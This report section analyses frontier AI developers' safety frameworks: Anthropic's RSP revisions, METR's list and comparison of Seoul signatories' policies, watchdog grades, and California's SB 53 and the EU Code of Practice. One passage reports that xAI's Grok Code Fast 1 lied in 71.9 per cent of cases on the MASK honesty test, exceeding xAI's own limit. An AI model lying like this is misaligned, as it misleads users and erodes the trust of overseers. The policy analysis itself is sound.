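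METR's Google DeepMind entry is based on the third version of the company's framework, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced, so the entry predates the April 2026 amendment. The entries for Meta and xAI are based on Meta's first framework and xAI's August 2025 text, so they may not reflect either company's current commitments.

Anthropic's revision is most relevant to the halting conditions. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause training or withdraw a model when the required protections were missing. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

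Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Stelling and colleagues report a counterargument from other researchers that companies may all lower their standards together if they tie them to each other's.

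Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two scenarios. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

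Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. Both commitments also cover only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, but no longer promises to stop if they prove inadequate.

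The old commitment also had an exception. Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.2 let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. But the old commitment applied by default, whereas Anthropic is now bound to delay only when particular facts about its competitors hold.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the pause as a commitment in the original policy. Stelling and colleagues note the loss of the unilateral pause, but credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind.

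Some of Anthropic's other commitments became stronger. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. An outside reviewer must assess any report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

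Under METR's method, Anthropic might still keep both of its marks for halting commitments. Its new commitments are conditional, but they are more specific than Nvidia's, which earned a mark. Anthropic may be more likely to lose its mark for capability elicitation. In version 3.4 of its policy, it promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but no longer requires tests on models without their safety training. It has also dropped the rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute triggers new tests, and the timetable now follows the regular risk reports.

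Anthropic has also shown that it may pause even when no binding condition requires it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models by 30 November 2026. The delay was to last six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), and chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it can pause whenever it thinks fit.

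## Which signatories published, and did METR's work shape what was expected of them?

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety policy, according to METR's public list. Six had not, and METR placed IBM and Samsung in neither group. The newer policies resemble METR's 2024 comparison in outline, but there is little evidence that companies or lawmakers took the outline from METR. There is a stronger case that METR's 2023 proposal influenced them.

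### METR's list

METR published the list on 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit. Its description names eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By December the list had twelve policies with their publication dates, plus the date of the last update for the four companies that had revised theirs. Below them METR named the signatories that had not published a policy, so readers could check who had missed the Seoul deadline.

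By November 2026 METR had removed the references to Seoul and the names of the companies without a policy, so the page no longer shows which signatories never published one. It is now an archive of successive policy versions. It has nine for Anthropic, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, including four dated between February and May 2026. The old list would have shown only the latest date, but readers can now compare the texts to see what Anthropic changed each time.

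METR has kept its statement that including a policy is not an endorsement of its substance.

### The twenty signatories in December 2025

| METR's classification | First sixteen signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety policy (12) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Naver, G42 | Nvidia, Magic |
| Had not published one (6) | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
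| Published a different kind of document (2) | IBM, Samsung | None |

Ten of the twelve companies with a policy are North American. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, and neither had Mistral, the only European signatory.

METR says it set IBM apart because the company summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. For Samsung, METR says only that the company has published an "on-device" framework. METR probably set it apart because a model small enough to run on a phone is not a frontier model. Together, the two decisions imply that a safety policy has to address severe risks and cover models powerful enough to pose them. A general account of responsible AI practice doesn't qualify, even if the company wrote it in response to the Seoul commitments. METR calls the IBM and Samsung texts "similar documents" published in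 response to the commitments in a footnote to its comparison, but leaves them out of the counts.

Cohere's place among the twelve is hard to reconcile with the decision on IBM. Its policy is mainly about risks to business customers and has no capability thresholds or halting conditions. The Seoul signatories committed to publishing a framework "focused on severe risks". Applying that phrase strictly could reduce the count to eleven policies, while accepting any document written in response to Seoul could raise it to fourteen.

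At least one of the six companies without a policy still had none in mid-2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), compiled by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and graded by a panel of seven experts, used evidence up to 3 June. It reported that Z.ai, Zhipu's current name, "has no published framework". It also advised Mistral to publish a "full" framework, which leaves open whether the company has a partial one. The panel gave Z.ai a D- and Mistral an F for safety frameworks. The index doesn't cover 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, so the evidence for those four is still METR's December list. On 20 November 2026, the December 2025 version of METR's comparison was still the current one, covering the same twelve companies.

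### Grading the same promise

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, assessed whether companies had done what they promised, a harder question than the one METR asked. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the original sixteen signatories. In a press release on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

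The press release names Mistral, Meta and xAI among the ten. Mistral is also missing from METR's list, but Meta and xAI are on it because both had published something. Meta's policy has all nine elements in METR's December table. Both accounts can be true, since a company can publish a policy and still leave out part of what it promised. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague in every company's policy, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. Such grades depend more on the grader's judgement than METR's list does, but they are better evidence of whether a company kept its promise.

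xAI shows how much a list of published policies can miss. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's later monitoring. The fuller version came in August, six months late. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the honesty test MASK, although the new policy's limit was half. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

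### Did companies work from METR's comparison?

METR published its comparison about six months before the Paris deadline, so companies that still had to write a policy could have used it as a checklist. Most of the newer policies don't look as if they were written that way. Capability elicitation was on METR's 2024 list, but METR found it in only four of the nine newer policies. One of the five without it, Magic's, already existed when the comparison came out. Even in METR's December 2025 table, only three of the nine companies, G42, Microsoft and Meta, had every element. A company could have read METR's list and left out whatever it found inconvenient, so the gaps are stronger evidence against close copying than against any influence at all.

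Among the newcomers publicly known to have had outside help, G42 has the policy that best matches METR's list, but that help came from an organisation other than METR. Campos (2025) says in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, which Campos founded, co-wrote the policy.

Companies also had a second list to work from, the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief on the components of safety policies, which METR linked to from its page. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, and Microsoft says in its policy that it helps to develop best practice there. Some Forum members also wrote policies that METR compared, so the two lists would probably overlap even if neither organisation had read the other's. A policy that resembles METR's list could therefore have taken its structure from the Forum, the first three policies or the Seoul text.

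The influence of "Common Elements" is clearest in another METR document, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical frontier developer. METR based it first on the Code of Practice and second on "Common Elements", then added material from SB 53 in November 2025. A key in the November version shows which passages come from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither. METR put the text in the public domain, so companies can copy it without permission.

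The sample is more specific than many real policies. In the August version, a model meets the cyberattack threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security at RAND's level 3. Before offering it to outsiders, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use the advanced hacking abilities. The November version proposes light tests at every doubling of effective compute, the interval OpenAI used in its first policy.

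METR says it doesn't believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels or is "state-of-the-art", and that the text does not represent its recommendations in the absence of regulation. It also has a template for "pre-frontier" AI, for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, and it invites companies considering a policy to get in touch.

All this shows that METR has tried to help companies write policies. An acknowledgment from a company, like the one Anthropic gave ARC Evals in 2023, would be better evidence that it succeeded, but METR does not name any company on its page as having used either template. The November sample may also have been a response to the law more than to Seoul, because by then the Code and SB 53 existed and twelve signatories had published.

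METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models for its research. Of the five, only Meta and Amazon wrote their first policies after METR's comparison appeared. The pilots gave METR a chance to influence those policies, but METR doesn't describe the pilots as help with drafting.

### Citations and contact with governments

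Researchers and officials use the comparison as a reference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than a hundred experts from 30 countries, cites the 2025 edition. Its bibliography also includes the company policies themselves, SaferAI's graded study and a Carnegie Endowment paper on "if-then commitments", so METR is one of several sources on the subject. Citing METR's comparison shows that the report's authors found it useful for describing company policies, but not that they adopted its nine elements as a standard.

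METR's staff also seem to have taken part in work on the Code of Practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matched company practices to the Code's measures in July 2025, five months before METR added passages from the Code to its own comparison. One of the paper's eight authors is Michael Chen, presumably the same person who later co-wrote METR's guide to the new regulations. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. This is a more direct route to influence than a citation, but METR doesn't say what the assistance consists of or whether it began before the Code was finished.

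The Code and SB 53 both have a lot in common with METR's list, but this is weaker evidence of METR's influence, because the Seoul commitments and the first three company policies came before METR's comparison. A lawmaker could have taken thresholds, security and mitigations from any of them. Gallagher argues that legislators built on the companies' voluntary policies because no law could pass without working with the industry's existing approach. If so, the comparison may have made those policies easier to consult, but the companies supplied the content. The evidence that METR's 2023 proposal shaped expectations is stronger, because Anthropic drew on the idea for the first such policy. METR also hoped from the start that regulators would build on what companies had tried.

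The comparison could matter more in future. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and the Code calls for frameworks that go beyond best practice. A count of what twelve companies have in common is a natural starting point for establishing that consensus. If regulators used it that way, METR's neutral description would become close to a minimum standard, although METR didn't design it as one.

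### What the law asks for

In December 2025 METR added extracts from the Code and California's SB 53 to its comparison. It cites the Code under all nine elements and SB 53 under all but two, halting development and capability elicitation. The table shows those two beside two elements that both texts cover.

| Common element | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached | A description of how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds |
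| Halting deployment | Put a model on the market only if its risks are acceptable | A description of how the developer reviews risks and mitigations when deciding to deploy |
| Halting development | Continue development only if the risks are acceptable | No passage cited |
| Capability elicitation | State-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model | No passage cited |

Even where METR cites both the Code and SB 53, their requirements differ in kind. The Code governs when a company may go ahead, although the company sets its own standard of acceptable risk, while SB 53 mostly specifies what a company must write about. Under SB 53, a developer could describe how it reviews risks before deployment without promising to hold a model back. METR cautions that it may have overlooked relevant elements of company policies, and that a gap between a policy and the law doesn't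 necessarily mean a company is breaking the law.

SB 53 adds a penalty for a company that breaks its own rules. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, explains that a large developer's commitments in its published framework are legally binding. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

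The wording of a commitment therefore matters more than it did under the Seoul commitments, which had no penalty. G42 writes that it must pause when its security falls short. If a company covered by SB 53 wrote the same, a regulator could check the security level and enforce the pause. The regulator would have a harder task if the company used Nvidia's wording, that it has mechanisms to pause "when necessary", because it would first have to prove that a pause was necessary.

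This gives companies a reason to promise less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. California therefore may not be able to enforce the commitments that METR quotes from Anthropic. Gallagher also considers the $1 million cap too low to deter a company such as OpenAI, which she values at $730 billion.

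The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details, but thinks companies shouldn't write them either. Her model is financial accounting, in which an independent board of experts sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

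SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to weaken its framework quietly, because it has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require more detailed frameworks than California's law does, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

The EU's rules apply more widely than California's. Unless the AI Office grants a waiver, the AI Act covers any company that has trained a model deployed in the EU using at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

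Companies that signed the Code were supposed to follow it from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Its powers now include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).
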